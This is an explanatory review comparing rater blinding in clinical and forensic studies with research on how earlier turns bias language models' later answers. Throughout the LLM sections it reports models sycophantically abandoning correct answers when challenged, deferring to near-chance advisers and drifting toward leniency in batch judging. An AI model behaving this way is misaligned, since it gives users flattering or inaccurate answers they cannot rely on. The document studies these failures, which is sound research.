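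Some trials use central raters, who interview patients by video or telephone from outside the clinic. The organizers can hide the visit number from these raters, who then don't know whether a high score would admit the patient or whether to expect improvement. Kobak, Leuchter and colleagues (2010), in *Site versus centralized raters in a clinical depression trial*, found a smaller placebo response with central raters than with raters at the clinic. But the central raters were also different people and worked remotely, so this result can't show how much hiding the visit number mattered. Central raters also haven't always made it easier to detect a drug's effect. In a trial of a combination treatment that included buspirone, the clinic's raters found a significant advantage over placebo, but the central raters did not.

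### Fingerprint examiners and their own past cases

Forensic researchers have come closer to a context reset by giving experts their own old cases in a new setting. For *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006), Dror, Charlton and Péron recruited five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. They took one pair of prints per examiner from the archives, which that examiner had judged a definite match about five years earlier. Two other experts, who knew nothing of the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

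The examiners had agreed to be tested within 12 months but didn't know when. A colleague handed each of them the old pair and said these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid train bombing case. The examiners were told to ignore this background and judge only the prints. One again called the pair a match, three now called it a definite non-match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

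Four of the five examiners changed their conclusions, but the sample is so small that the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate of change runs from 28 to over 99 percent. The study also had no control group that saw its old prints again in a neutral context, and examiners sometimes contradict themselves even without a misleading story. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite research in which examiners who saw the same prints again reached different conclusions about 10 percent of the time. If that rate applied here, and the examiners changed their minds independently, four or more changes among five would happen in about one in 2,000 studies. Ordinary inconsistency is therefore a poor explanation, unless these prints were unusually hard to judge.

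Dror and colleagues argue, less convincingly, that if the sample had been ten times as large and none of the additional examiners had changed a decision, roughly 10 percent of examiners would still have proved susceptible. But without a control group, a rate that low would be indistinguishable from ordinary inconsistency.

Dror and colleagues did the reverse of a context reset, adding a strong influence instead of removing one. In the patch example, the equivalent would be opening a new chat and telling the model that another reviewer had wrongly approved the same patch.

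### How much does blinding change ratings?

*Blinding* a rater means withholding information that could sway the rating, such as treatment, time point or authorship. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) measured the effect of blinding using 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed.

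The odds ratio for each trial is the odds of a bad outcome with the new treatment divided by the odds without it, so a value below 1 favors the treatment. On average, the odds ratios from unblinded assessors were 0.64 times those from blinded assessors, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.96. If blinded assessors arrived at an odds ratio of 0.80, for example, unblinded assessors would typically arrive at about 0.51. The unblinded assessors were too optimistic about both groups, recording 35 percent fewer failures than the blinded assessors in the treated group and 18 percent fewer in the control group.

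Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78 percent of assessments, and correcting the judgments of about 3 percent of a trial's patients was typically enough to remove the bias. To see how so few patients can matter, suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, and blinded assessors count 25 failures with the treatment and 30 without it, an odds ratio of 0.78. If unblinded assessors count six of the treated failures (3 percent of all patients) as successes and agree about everyone else, the odds ratio drops to 0.55.

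The same group found a similar bias in 2013 for measurement scales, such as illness severity scores. Across 16 trials, unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment effect by 68 percent, with a confidence interval from 14 to 230 percent. The scale in the most biased trial had a good record of agreement between raters, but agreement doesn't prevent bias if the raters all hope for the same result.

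A larger study with a different method found no such effect. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020), by Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues including Hróbjartsson, compared blinded and unblinded trials of similar treatments, using 142 meta-analyses that covered 1,153 trials. In the 46 meta-analyses where observers judged subjective outcomes, trials with unblinded observers did not report larger benefits on average. The ratio of unblinded to blinded odds ratios was 1.01, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.86 to 1.18.

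In the 2012 review, blinded and unblinded assessors judged largely the same patients, so the gap between their ratings is hard to explain by anything except what they knew. But few trials use both kinds of assessor, and those that do may not be typical. Moustgaard and colleagues covered far more of medicine, but their blinded and unblinded trials differed in other ways. For instance, the unblinded trials may have admitted a broader range of patients and supervised their treatment less closely, which could make the treatment look less effective and hide an exaggeration by the assessors. Moustgaard and colleagues acknowledge that blinding may matter less than researchers have believed, but still recommend it wherever feasible.

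The within-trial evidence is more direct, and it indicates that a rater's knowledge can change a rating. It does not establish how large the change is in a given trial. In the 2012 review, the ratios for individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their average to correct other trials.

### What carries over to models

When testing a language model, a researcher can delete the earlier conversation instead of using a washout period. Deletion takes effect at once, whereas a washout is gradual and a doctor has to infer from pharmacology that it has lasted long enough. The researcher can check the deletion by reading the text the model receives, because an earlier approval can't reach the new answer any other way.

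Doctors running a crossover trial accept the risk of carryover because they can't give the same patient both treatments from the same starting point. A researcher can do the equivalent with a language model by showing it the same patch with and without the earlier conversation, in separate runs that don't affect each other. In the terms of the crossover model, it is as if every patient received both A and B in period 1. The comparison has no carryover term, and each patch still serves as its own control.

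The crossover model is also useful for studying conversational momentum within a single conversation. The researcher wants to measure λ, which a doctor would treat as a nuisance because it spoils the comparison of A and B. The researcher can ask two questions in both orders and see how each answer changes when the other question comes first.

Evaluators can blind a model by hiding the conversation's history and who wrote the patch. Starting a new context without the first approval is like not telling a central rater the visit number, and removing signs of who wrote the patch is like not telling an assessor which treatment a patient received. The material can still reveal what was hidden. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which blinded assessors had clearly become unblinded, for example because an X-ray showed the ceramic used in the experimental treatment. A code comment such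 as "fixed as agreed above" would similarly reveal that the patch came out of an earlier conversation.

The blinding trials also give a reason not to rely on overall agreement between clean and conversational answers. If the two agree on 97 patches in 100, but the model approves the other three only at the end of a conversation, the conversation has biased it toward approval, just as hope biased the unblinded assessors.

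A radiologist who comes back to a scan after 50 days has probably forgotten it, but waiting alone doesn't remove an earlier answer from a language model's context. If the programmer comes back to her chat after 50 days, the software still sends the model the first approval word for word, unless the service has trimmed or summarized the conversation. Unrelated turns in between may weaken that approval's influence, because they make it a smaller part of the context and move it further from the new question, but only experiments can show by how much.

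## What happens when the same question is asked again in the same conversation?

If the programmer repeats her question about the patch, the model will probably approve it again. If she asks "Are you sure?", it may apologize and reject the patch. The first approval makes a second one more likely and a challenge makes it less likely, even when the conversation contains no new facts about the patch. A study that measures only one of these effects can make the same model seem stubborn or fickle.

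Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues measured both in one experiment in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025). The figures below come from the 2025 preprint; *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in 2026.

### Showing and hiding the first answer

Most of the results are for Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google whose weights anyone can download. Each question gave a city and two latitudes, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak, and the model had to pick the city's correct latitude. It was right about 76 percent of the time.

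The researchers didn't ask the model how sure it was. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token, and they read the logits for "a" and "b" at the point where the model gave its answer. With *x*(a) and *x*(b) for the two logits, the confidence in option a is

*c* = exp(*x*(a)/τ) / [exp(*x*(a)/τ) + exp(*x*(b)/τ)].

Setting τ to 1 gives the probabilities from which the software sampled the answer. Those were too extreme, so the researchers used τ = 3.3, which best matched confidence to accuracy on 40,000 other questions. Reading the logits adds nothing to the context, so it can't affect the model's second answer.

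The second prompt contained the original question and a new message with advice from another model. This adviser was fictional, so the researchers could choose its answers and accuracy. The prompt varied in three ways. Gemma's first answer was either visible or replaced by "xx". The adviser's answer agreed with Gemma's first answer, opposed it, or was also replaced by "xx" (neutral advice). The adviser's stated accuracy ranged from 50 to 100 percent in steps of ten. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the resulting 36 conditions (2 × 3 × 6).

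Kumaran and colleagues counted a change of mind whenever the final answer differed from the first, even if the model could no longer see the first.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | about 12% | 0% |
| Agreeing | near 0% | 0% |
| Opposing | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

(The 12 percent follows from the other figures in its column.) The averages are the study's best-known result, but about four fifths of the gap between them comes from the row with opposing advice. Seeing its own answer mainly made Gemma less likely to change it when the advice disagreed. Neutral advice led to fewer changes even when the answer was hidden, and to none when it was visible.

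People rate an option more favorably once they have chosen it, which psychologists call *choice-supportive bias*. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* tested up to 19 models on tasks adapted from the human experiments and found that the models may also evaluate options in ways that support their first choice.

The relative strength of the two effects differed across models. Under neutral advice, GPT-4o changed 35.2 percent of its answers when the first answer was hidden and 0.7 percent when it was shown. Under opposing advice, it changed 87.9 percent when the first answer was hidden and 83.8 percent when it was shown, so seeing the answer made little difference. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, changed 42.6 percent of its answers when the first answer was hidden and 18.1 percent when it was shown, averaged over all kinds of advice.

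These models are now old, but there is newer evidence of the same kind from questions about videos. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), replacing models' earlier replies with a consistent wrong answer lowered accuracy on the final question in all six models tested, by 2.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 28.9 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. In a further test on seven models, deleting the earlier replies made the final answer depend more on the video frames. So an earlier answer may influence a later one partly by making the model rely less on the evidence.

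### Copying, or keeping to its own answer?

A model could stick to a visible answer by copying it without processing the question again. To check this, Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma a task it never got wrong, saying which of two numbers is even, and in one condition replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5 percent of these planted answers, averaged over the kinds of advice, compared with 8.8 percent of its real ones, so it was clearly still processing the question. But it kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, and copying or something close to it isn't ruled out in those cases.

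Another possibility is that text in the context outweighs knowledge stored in the weights. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so both the answer and the evidence for it were in the context. The bias stayed about the same size, with Gemma changing 33.2 percent of its answers when they were hidden and 17.2 percent when they were visible.

The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model of similar size. Gemma chose a different answer in 31.3 percent of cases when the first answer was hidden and 33.2 percent when it was shown, a difference well within chance. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency and not from anchoring on any visible answer.

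That conclusion is reasonable for Gemma, but the new prompt both attributed the answer to another model and added that this model's accuracy was unknown. The added information is itself a reason to discount the answer. A cleaner test would give the same information about accuracy in both prompts.

### How much should opposing advice count?

Opposing advice should change some answers, so a high rate of change isn't an error in itself. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma with an ideal observer who updates by Bayes' rule. If the observer has confidence *c* in an answer, and an adviser with accuracy *a* picks the other option, the new confidence is

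*c*(1 − *a*) / [*c*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)*a*].

For *c* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.7, the rule gives 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, so the observer becomes less sure but keeps the answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as the rule prescribes. In this example, a drop of that size would take confidence from 0.8 to about 0.37, and the answer would flip. Agreeing advice moved Gemma's confidence only 1.1 times as far as the rule prescribes. The ratios for GPT-4o were 2.44 for opposing advice and 1.08 for agreeing advice.

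The formula also implies that an ideal observer switches only when *c* is smaller than *a*, that is, when the adviser is more likely to be right than the model. An adviser with 50 percent accuracy is no better than chance, so its advice should not change the answer. Yet with such an adviser, Gemma switched more often than not whenever its confidence was below 0.77. This threshold rose to 0.92 for advisers with 60 percent accuracy and 0.96 for those with 70 percent.

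One weakness of the standard is that it assumes the adviser's errors are unrelated to the model's. According to the prompt, both had trained on the same dataset, so a careful reader might expect them to share mistakes, though that wouldn't justify deferring to a coin toss.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have taught models to defer to others. They add that ordinary sycophancy should make models overreact to both agreement and disagreement, whereas these models overreacted only to disagreement.

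When the first answer was visible and the advice opposed it, the two biases pushed confidence in opposite directions. In Gemma 3 27B, a larger version, they almost canceled, leaving average confidence in the first answer within 0.01 of the ideal observer's. Its confidence was 0.34 too low when the answer was hidden and the advice opposed it, and 0.14 too high when the answer was visible and the advice was neutral. A researcher who tested only visible answers with opposing advice would have wrongly concluded that the model weighs criticism about right.

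### A baseline that is not a full reset

The experiment's baseline condition hides the model's first answer and gives neutral advice. The model has no new information and no earlier answer to stick to, so any changes come from random sampling or the wording of the second prompt. Gemma's confidence in this condition was almost perfectly calibrated, which suggests that the two-turn format did not distort its judgments much.

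Replacing the model's first answer with a placeholder still doesn't give it a clean context. The model receives the first question, its own reply that reads "My answer is xx", and a notice that "Your original answer has been replaced by xx." It then receives a description of an adviser whose answer is also missing, and is told that it may change its original answer if it wants. All of this indicates that the model has answered before, and the invitation to change could suggest that it should.

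Sampling alone may explain less of the baseline than one would expect. The software drew answers at τ = 1, while the calibrated scale uses τ = 3.3. A calibrated confidence of 0.8 therefore corresponds to a sampling probability of about 0.99, and two draws from an identical prompt would disagree only 2 percent of the time. If a model changes such answers much more often than that, the altered prompt is the likelier cause. GPT-4o changed 35.2 percent of its answers in the baseline. A full reset, in which it gets the first prompt twice in separate contexts, would show how often it contradicts itself when the prompt stays the same.

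Placeholder replies can cause errors of their own. *The Cost of Conversation* also tested replacing every earlier reply with the word "Noted." This raised accuracy in four of six models. But Kimi-VL-A3B also answered "Noted." to 2,126 of the 3,218 final questions, and its accuracy fell from 20.8 to 7.9 percent.

The main comparison is still valid. The shown and hidden conditions share nearly all their wording, so the difference between them is a good estimate of the effect of a visible answer. But the hidden condition's score shouldn't be treated as the model's true score in a clean context.

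### Challenging a model again and again

Other researchers leave the first answer in place and vary the pressure on the model to change it. In an early study, *Ask Again, Then Fail*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked the then-current version of ChatGPT "Are you sure?" after each correct answer to a set of yes-or-no questions. Its accuracy fell from 67 to 22 percent. The model abandoned two thirds of its correct answers, more than the half expected if it had chosen at random, so the question evidently worked as a hint that the answer was wrong.

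*Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with eight kinds of follow-up, including rudeness, appeals to expertise and the suggestion of a specific wrong answer. The main finding was that a model's accuracy on the first answer is a poor guide to its consistency afterward. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest initial accuracy, 85 percent, but averaged 63 percent over the follow-up rounds. GPT-4o began at 78 percent and averaged 71 percent.

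Three of the same researchers, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), later repeated the test on reasoning models in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*. They followed each correct answer with eight different challenges in random order. Eight of the nine models were more consistent than GPT-4o; the exception was Claude 4.5. GPT-5.1 kept the correct answer through all eight rounds on 545 of 578 questions, while Claude 4.5 did so on 317 of 664. Suggesting a particular wrong answer was among the most effective challenges for every model, and claiming to be an expert was generally the least effective. When a model abandoned the correct answer, it most often stayed wrong for at least two rounds and then returned to it, so a study with fewer rounds would have recorded many of these cases as permanent reversals.

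How firm a model looks can also depend on the questions. *Who Flips?* (2026) presented seven frontier models with counterarguments and found that the rate of reversal varied strongly with the subject. The rate also depended more on which model was challenged than on which model had written the counterargument. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) challenged four models on 200 reasoning and mathematics problems with messages such as "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!" Some models abandoned correct answers while others kept them, and differences in initial accuracy did not fully explain why.

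Challenging only correct answers can make the challenge seem more harmful than it is. Suppose a model gets a question right in 70 percent of clean runs. If a researcher keeps only the runs in which it was right and asks again independently, 30 percent of the new answers will be wrong even without any pressure. Within the same conversation, commitment to the first answer makes a change less likely, so the size of the error is hard to guess. Researchers can account for both effects by including a repeat without any challenge.

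According to the counts in Li and colleagues (2026), the follow-up rounds covered only questions the model had already answered correctly, so scores from those rounds aren't comparable with initial accuracy. GPT-5.1's 98.9 percent is the share of those correct answers that the model kept, while its initial accuracy of 82.6 percent is for all questions. This selection undercuts the paper's suggestion that several models scored higher in the follow-up rounds because they used them to recover from errors.

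### Right and wrong answers as a Markov chain

He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* by tracking wrong answers as well as right ones. They asked multiple-choice questions and then repeated one message, such as "Think again" or "You are wrong", for nine further turns. They modeled the results as a *Markov chain*, in which the chance of moving to a new state depends only on the current state.

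The chain has two states, correct and incorrect. Suppose that on each turn a model abandons 20 percent of its correct answers and corrects 10 percent of its incorrect ones, and that it starts with half of its answers correct. After one challenge its accuracy is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

After a second it is 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.1, or 0.415. The decline slows with each turn, since there are fewer correct answers left to lose and more incorrect ones to repair. It stops when losses and repairs balance. If *q* is the probability of abandoning a correct answer and *r* the probability of correcting an incorrect one, the accuracy *A* at that point satisfies *Aq* = (1 − *A*)*r*, so

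*A* = *r* / (*q* + *r*).

Here that is 0.1/0.3, or one third. The starting accuracy doesn't appear in the formula, so a model that started at 90 percent would also end up at one third.

He and colleagues estimated *q* and *r* from real conversations about MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. The drop from first-turn accuracy to the steady state averaged 6.6 percentage points for GPT-4.1-nano and 12 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash across three follow-up messages. (Their abstract gives about 8 points for Gemini because that average includes runs with reworded questions.) Both models are small and older.

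Part of that decline is a forecast. Under "Are you sure?", Gemini's accuracy started at 41.4 percent and never fell below 36.4 percent in ten turns, but the chain's predicted steady state is 25.8 percent. Reaching that level would take many more turns, and the forecast assumes that the transition rates stay the same. They may change, because the tenth answer follows nine earlier answers and nine challenges, and because some questions are so easy that the model will never abandon its answer. The chain tracked average accuracy well over the turns that He and colleagues observed. For "Think again", its prediction for the tenth turn was off by 0.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 for Gemini.

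The researchers also ran a control that most such studies lack, in which they gave Gemini 500 of the questions and repeated each one nine times without challenging its answers. Accuracy changed by only 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points. Repetition alone therefore had little effect, and most of the decline in the main experiment came from the follow-up messages.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, accuracy went up. GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10 percent correct and gained roughly 2 points. The model may have improved without reasoning any better. Random guessing among five options averages 20 percent, so a model that starts below that level can improve just by switching answers. He and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

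The steady state also shows why accuracy should not be used to measure stability. In the example above, accuracy stays at one third, yet on every turn about 7 percent of all answers change from right to wrong and another 7 percent change from wrong to right. These figures leave out switches from one wrong option to another, since the answer is wrong both before and after.

### What persistence and reversal reveal

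In Kumaran and colleagues' neutral conditions, when Gemma could not see its first answer, it changed its mind more often the less confident it had been. When it could see the answer, it never changed its mind, so asking again without challenging the answer could not distinguish a near guess from a firm judgment. If other models behave the same way, the programmer learns almost nothing new from the second approval.

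Persistence under a challenge is more informative, because low confidence made Gemma more likely to change its answer. A researcher could measure the strength of a judgment by raising the stated accuracy of an opposing adviser until the answer flips. However, the flipping point would reflect both confidence in the answer and sensitivity to criticism, which varies between models. This method could help rank a single model's answers under one fixed challenge, but it would be a poor way to compare models.

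A reversal doesn't show that the first judgment was weak or that the model found a mistake. Gemma often gave up answers it held with a confidence of 0.7 when a coin toss contradicted them. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) gave ten models a question with supporting evidence and then withdrew a piece of that evidence. On one of its datasets, the models got 93.1 percent of cases right when the withdrawal called for a new answer, but only 46.7 percent when the remaining evidence still supported the old one, because they often dropped the conclusion along with the evidence. Across all the datasets, accuracy in cases where the old answer still held fell from its initial level by 30.3 points without step-by-step reasoning and by 10.7 points with it.

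If the programmer's model rejects the patch after she asks "Are you sure?", she should look at the reason it gives. She can test a specific flaw, such as a discount code that customers can apply twice, and that flaw would matter just as much if the model had found it in a clean context. If the model apologizes without naming a flaw, its answer is mostly evidence about how it responds to doubt.

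## Do a model's earlier answers change its judgments of other questions?

Suppose the programmer's company pastes one patch after another into a single conversation and asks whether each is safe to merge. Each patch is new, so the model has no earlier answer to repeat. But by the eleventh patch, the context contains the previous ten and the model's verdicts on them. A run of rejections might make another rejection more likely, or it might make a mediocre patch look good by comparison. Companies also use models to mark exam answers and moderate comments in long batches, because sending the instructions once costs less than repeating them for every item.

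### Verdicts after a run of "yes" or "no"

In *AMEL* (short for "accumulated message effects on LLM judgments"), Temkit (2026) tested whether a model's earlier answers change its judgments of other questions. The study used 84,088 requests to 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The models judged whether code was production-ready, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each domain had 21 test items: seven clearly good, seven borderline and seven clearly bad.

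A model judged each item in a clean context and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier turns about other items. The earlier answers were 90 percent "no", 90 percent "yes", or balanced between the two. Temkit supplied these answers, which were all correct, with "no" for bad code and "yes" for good code. Each combination ran ten times.

The bias score is the share of answers that match a target after the history, minus the share that match it in the clean context. The target is "yes" for the mostly-yes histories and "no" for the other two. A positive score after a mostly-no history means the model said "no" more often than in the clean context.

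The average score was −0.054, or about five percentage points. Temkit interprets this as a push toward "no", but the scores for the separate kinds of history show the opposite.

| Earlier answers | Target | Mean score | Change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Balanced | "no" | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

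Every kind of conversation history made "yes" more common. The headline figure understates this shift because it averages two scores that count "no" answers with one that counts "yes" answers, so the changes partly cancel out. If all three scores count "yes" answers, the average increase is about nine points.

Other results in the paper confirm this direction. In clean contexts, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" an average probability of 0.13 on the code questions, so its rate of "no" could hardly have risen by more than 13 points. After 50 balanced turns, that rate had changed by 30 points, so it must have fallen. The same model rejected the comment "This company is terrible and their CEO should be ashamed" in all ten clean runs but accepted it in all ten runs that followed a history of mostly "no" answers.

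An earlier summary in *AMEL*, chutapp's public repository for the code and data, described the effect as a shift toward the more common answer in the history. The table contradicts that too, because "yes" was six points more common after mostly-no histories than after mostly-yes ones. This suggests that a gatekeeper that has just rejected ten patches would be more lenient with the eleventh than one that has just approved ten.

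### What survives the correction

Negative histories had a stronger effect than positive ones. On the same items, they changed the rate of the target answer by an average of 16.9 points, counting changes in either direction, compared with 11.1 points for positive histories (a ratio of 1.52). But negative histories mostly pushed answers toward "yes", so this result doesn't support the idea that earlier rejections lead to more rejections.

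The effect was also larger where the model was unsure. The average score was −0.041 for items that got the same answer in every clean run and −0.135 for those with the most divided answers. Temkit reports a correlation of 0.47 between the model's uncertainty about an item and the absolute size of the change, but chance alone would produce some of that correlation. For an item with a true approval rate of one half, two sets of ten clean runs would differ by about 18 percentage points on average.

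Longer histories had almost the same effect as shorter ones. The correlation between length and score was −0.001 overall, and its absolute value was at most 0.055 for any one kind of history. The shortest history had five turns, so the effect could have leveled off anywhere between the first turn and the fifth. However, in a follow-up that read probabilities directly, Llama 3.2 3B's probability of "yes" was 13 points higher after 50 mostly-yes turns than after five.

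In another follow-up, five one-sided turns had no visible effect of their own, though Temkit concludes that they are enough to produce the full effect wherever they appear. GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B judged code after 50 turns, five one-sided and 45 balanced. The scores were −0.36 with the five at the start, −0.39 with them at the end and −0.38 with them spread out. After 50 balanced turns alone, the two models scored −0.30 and −0.45, an average of −0.375.

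About 7 percent of responses could not be classified as "yes" or "no", often because the model said that it depended on something, and this makes the size of the effect uncertain. The share was 9.7 percent in clean contexts and between 6.3 and 7.4 percent after a history. The headline effect has a Cohen's *d* of −0.17, meaning that the average score is 0.17 standard deviations below zero. When Temkit filled in the missing answers in the two most extreme ways, *d* ranged from −0.32 to −0.03. Neither extreme is plausible, but −0.03 is close to no effect. The range also describes the mixed score, so it doesn't put limits on the drift toward "yes".

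Comparisons between models have the same problem. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both had a *d* of −0.17, half the size of GPT-4.1 Nano's −0.34, which suggests that stronger models are less affected. Temkit calls Qwen3 4B "contrarian" because its score was positive, but a model that followed its history or drifted toward "no" in general would also have a positive score.

One possible reason that any history of judgments makes a model more lenient is that "production-ready" is a vague standard. A model that sees a single piece of code has to decide for itself how strict to be, and earlier examples of accepted and rejected code could show it. Consistent with this, 50 balanced judgments had an effect of 30 points for GPT-4.1 Nano and 45 for Llama, while 50 factual questions, such as the capital of France, had an effect of only 5 and 18 points. If this explanation is correct, some of the carryover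 is information about the standard and not conversational momentum. The verdicts given without any history may even have been too strict, since GPT-4.1 Nano's average "yes" probability of 0.13 is low for a set in which a third of the code was meant to be clearly good.

### Earlier items or earlier verdicts?

Temkit's histories changed the earlier items and verdicts together, so either could have caused the shift. Xie and Alanwar (2026) separated the two in *Judged in Company*. They gave models 25 items in one prompt and asked for all the verdicts in a single structured answer. The model writes the verdicts in order, so its first eleven verdicts are in the context when it writes the twelfth, even though the conversation has no separate turns.

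Five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged 2,000 social media comments for harm, 2,000 students' answers for correctness and 2,000 reviews for their star rating. Sorting the items into new random batches changed 11 to 22 percent of the decisions about harm and correctness. Trivial edits, such as renaming the item labels or rewording the instructions, changed at most 8.4 percent. For four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, new batches changed 6 to 15 percent. One model graded a correct student answer as correct when the answer appeared alone, partly correct in two batches and correct again in a third, each time with high confidence.

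To find the cause, Xie and Alanwar stopped the smaller models just before a verdict and edited the preceding text. Replacing only the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7 to 23 percent of decisions, replacing only the other items' texts changed 9 to 26 percent, and replacing both changed 9 to 22 percent. The two effects therefore don't simply add up, and when only the verdicts or only the texts were replaced, part of the change may have come from verdicts that no longer fit the texts beside them. The content of the verdicts also mattered. Lowering each earlier verdict by one level changed 8 to 54 percent of decisions, while substituting the verdicts the model gave when it judged the same items alone changed only 2 to 12 percent.

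Such large numbers of changed decisions can go with small changes in the underlying scores. Suppose that a model's decision depends on whether an item's internal score is above a cutoff, and that the batch nudges this score up or down. Let *D* be the share of the variation in scores that comes from the batch. If scores follow a bell curve and the cutoff is at the median, two random batches will disagree about a fraction

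arccos(1 − *D*) / π

of the items. A share of 1 percent changes 4.5 percent of decisions, and a share of 10 percent changes 14.4 percent, because even a small nudge can tip the many items near the cutoff.

Accuracy can stay the same even when individual judgments change. If two batches each get 30 percent of the same yes-or-no decisions wrong, but only 25 percent are wrong in both, the batches disagree on 10 percent of the items even though each is 70 percent accurate. In the experiment, AUROC, a standard accuracy measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, never differed by more than 0.033 between single and batched grading in the smaller models.

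Even the majority vote over 15 random batches disagreed with single-item grading on 8.4 to 17.8 percent of decisions. Single-item grading wasn't always better on those items, since the batch majority matched the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task. The effect of batching also varied by task. New batches changed only 2.9 to 3.9 percent of decisions about whether a review gave at least four stars, a question the models found easy.

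### How one word affects the next answer

Armstrong narrowed the difference between two contexts to a single word. Armstrong told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey, asked it two questions about the same thing, and fixed its first answer as "Yes" or "No". Any difference in the second answer must come from that word.

The measure uses the log-odds of "Yes", which is the natural logarithm of the probability of "Yes" divided by the probability of "No". For a first question *q*₁ and a second question *q*₂, the *coupling* is

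κ = log-odds of Yes to *q*₂ after "Yes" to *q*₁ − log-odds of Yes to *q*₂ after "No" to *q*₁.

Suppose two of the questions are "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?", and the model says that chess is physically demanding with probability 0.4 after "Yes" to the first question and 0.2 after "No". The log-odds are ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 and ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, so the coupling is 0.98. The odds that the model calls chess physically demanding are about 2.7 times as high after "Yes" as after "No". Coupling can also be negative. If the second question were "Is chess mainly a hobby?" and the probabilities of "Yes" were 0.5 after "Yes" to the first question and 0.7 after "No", the coupling would be −0.85.

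Armstrong tested 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters on 3,600 ordered pairs of questions about 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. In 21 of the models, the first answer changed the probability of "Yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the other, Qwen3-0.6B, the average change was 71 points.

The share of pairs with positive coupling ranged from 12 percent in one model to 100 percent in another, and it was below half in 15 of the 22 models, so a "Yes" often made the next "Yes" less likely. That fits the drift in Temkit's data, where a run of "no" answers didn't make "no" more common. However, Armstrong's questions were about the same thing, while Temkit's were about different items.

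### A shared direction inside the model

Each token in a model has a long list of numbers, called its residual stream, which every layer updates. Armstrong subtracted the list at a fixed "No" answer from the list at a fixed "Yes" answer, which gives a direction in the model's internal space. Averaging this direction over many questions gives a shared direction, *g*.

To test whether this direction matters, Armstrong removed it while the model was answering. If *h* is a token's list of numbers, *g* has length 1 and *m* is the usual amount of *g* in ordinary text, the edit replaces *h* with

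*h* − (*h*·*g* − *m*)*g*.

Every token then has the same ordinary amount of *g*, whatever the first answer was, and the rest of *h* is unchanged. When Armstrong applied this over a band of layers and tested it on questions not used to estimate *g*, at most 17 percent of the coupling remained in any model. Removing a random direction instead left nearly all of the coupling in most models.

So the first answer affects the second mainly through one direction, even across topics as different as chess and politicians. It is less certain what the direction represents, because removing *g* also changed some models' answers to questions asked alone. In the least disruptive version of the edit, 16 of the 19 models trained to follow instructions kept at least 90 percent of these answers, but the other three kept 60, 66 and 78 percent. Armstrong concludes that *g* carries part of a model's general disposition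 to answer yes or no. The fixed answer was always in the model's own turn, so the experiment doesn't show whether a "Yes" from someone else would have had the same effect.

The direction's effect on the second answer also differs from question to question. Armstrong added a fixed amount of *g* to the model's state and recorded how its answer to each second question changed. This change predicted the coupling well in most models, but the strength of *g* after the first answer predicted it poorly. The system prompt can matter as much as the question. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the share of positive couplings rose from 12 percent with the survey prompt to 81 percent when the prompt asked for a helpful assistant.

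### When is coupling reasonable?

A model's earlier answer may affect a later one through ordinary consistency. A person who has just called chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby, and someone who thinks most politicians are dishonest should hesitate to call them trustworthy. The survey prompt makes this explanation more plausible, because if the model is playing a random adult, that adult's first answer is evidence about their other opinions, and a good simulation should use it.

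Probability theory offers a partial test. Suppose that all of a model's answers come from one coherent set of probabilities for the four possible combinations of answers. With *P*(YN) for the probability of "Yes" to the first question and "No" to the second, and so on, the coupling becomes

κ = ln [*P*(YY) *P*(NN) / (*P*(YN) *P*(NY))].

Swapping the order of the two questions exchanges *P*(YN) and *P*(NY) but doesn't change κ. A judge that was only being consistent would therefore show equal coupling in both orders.

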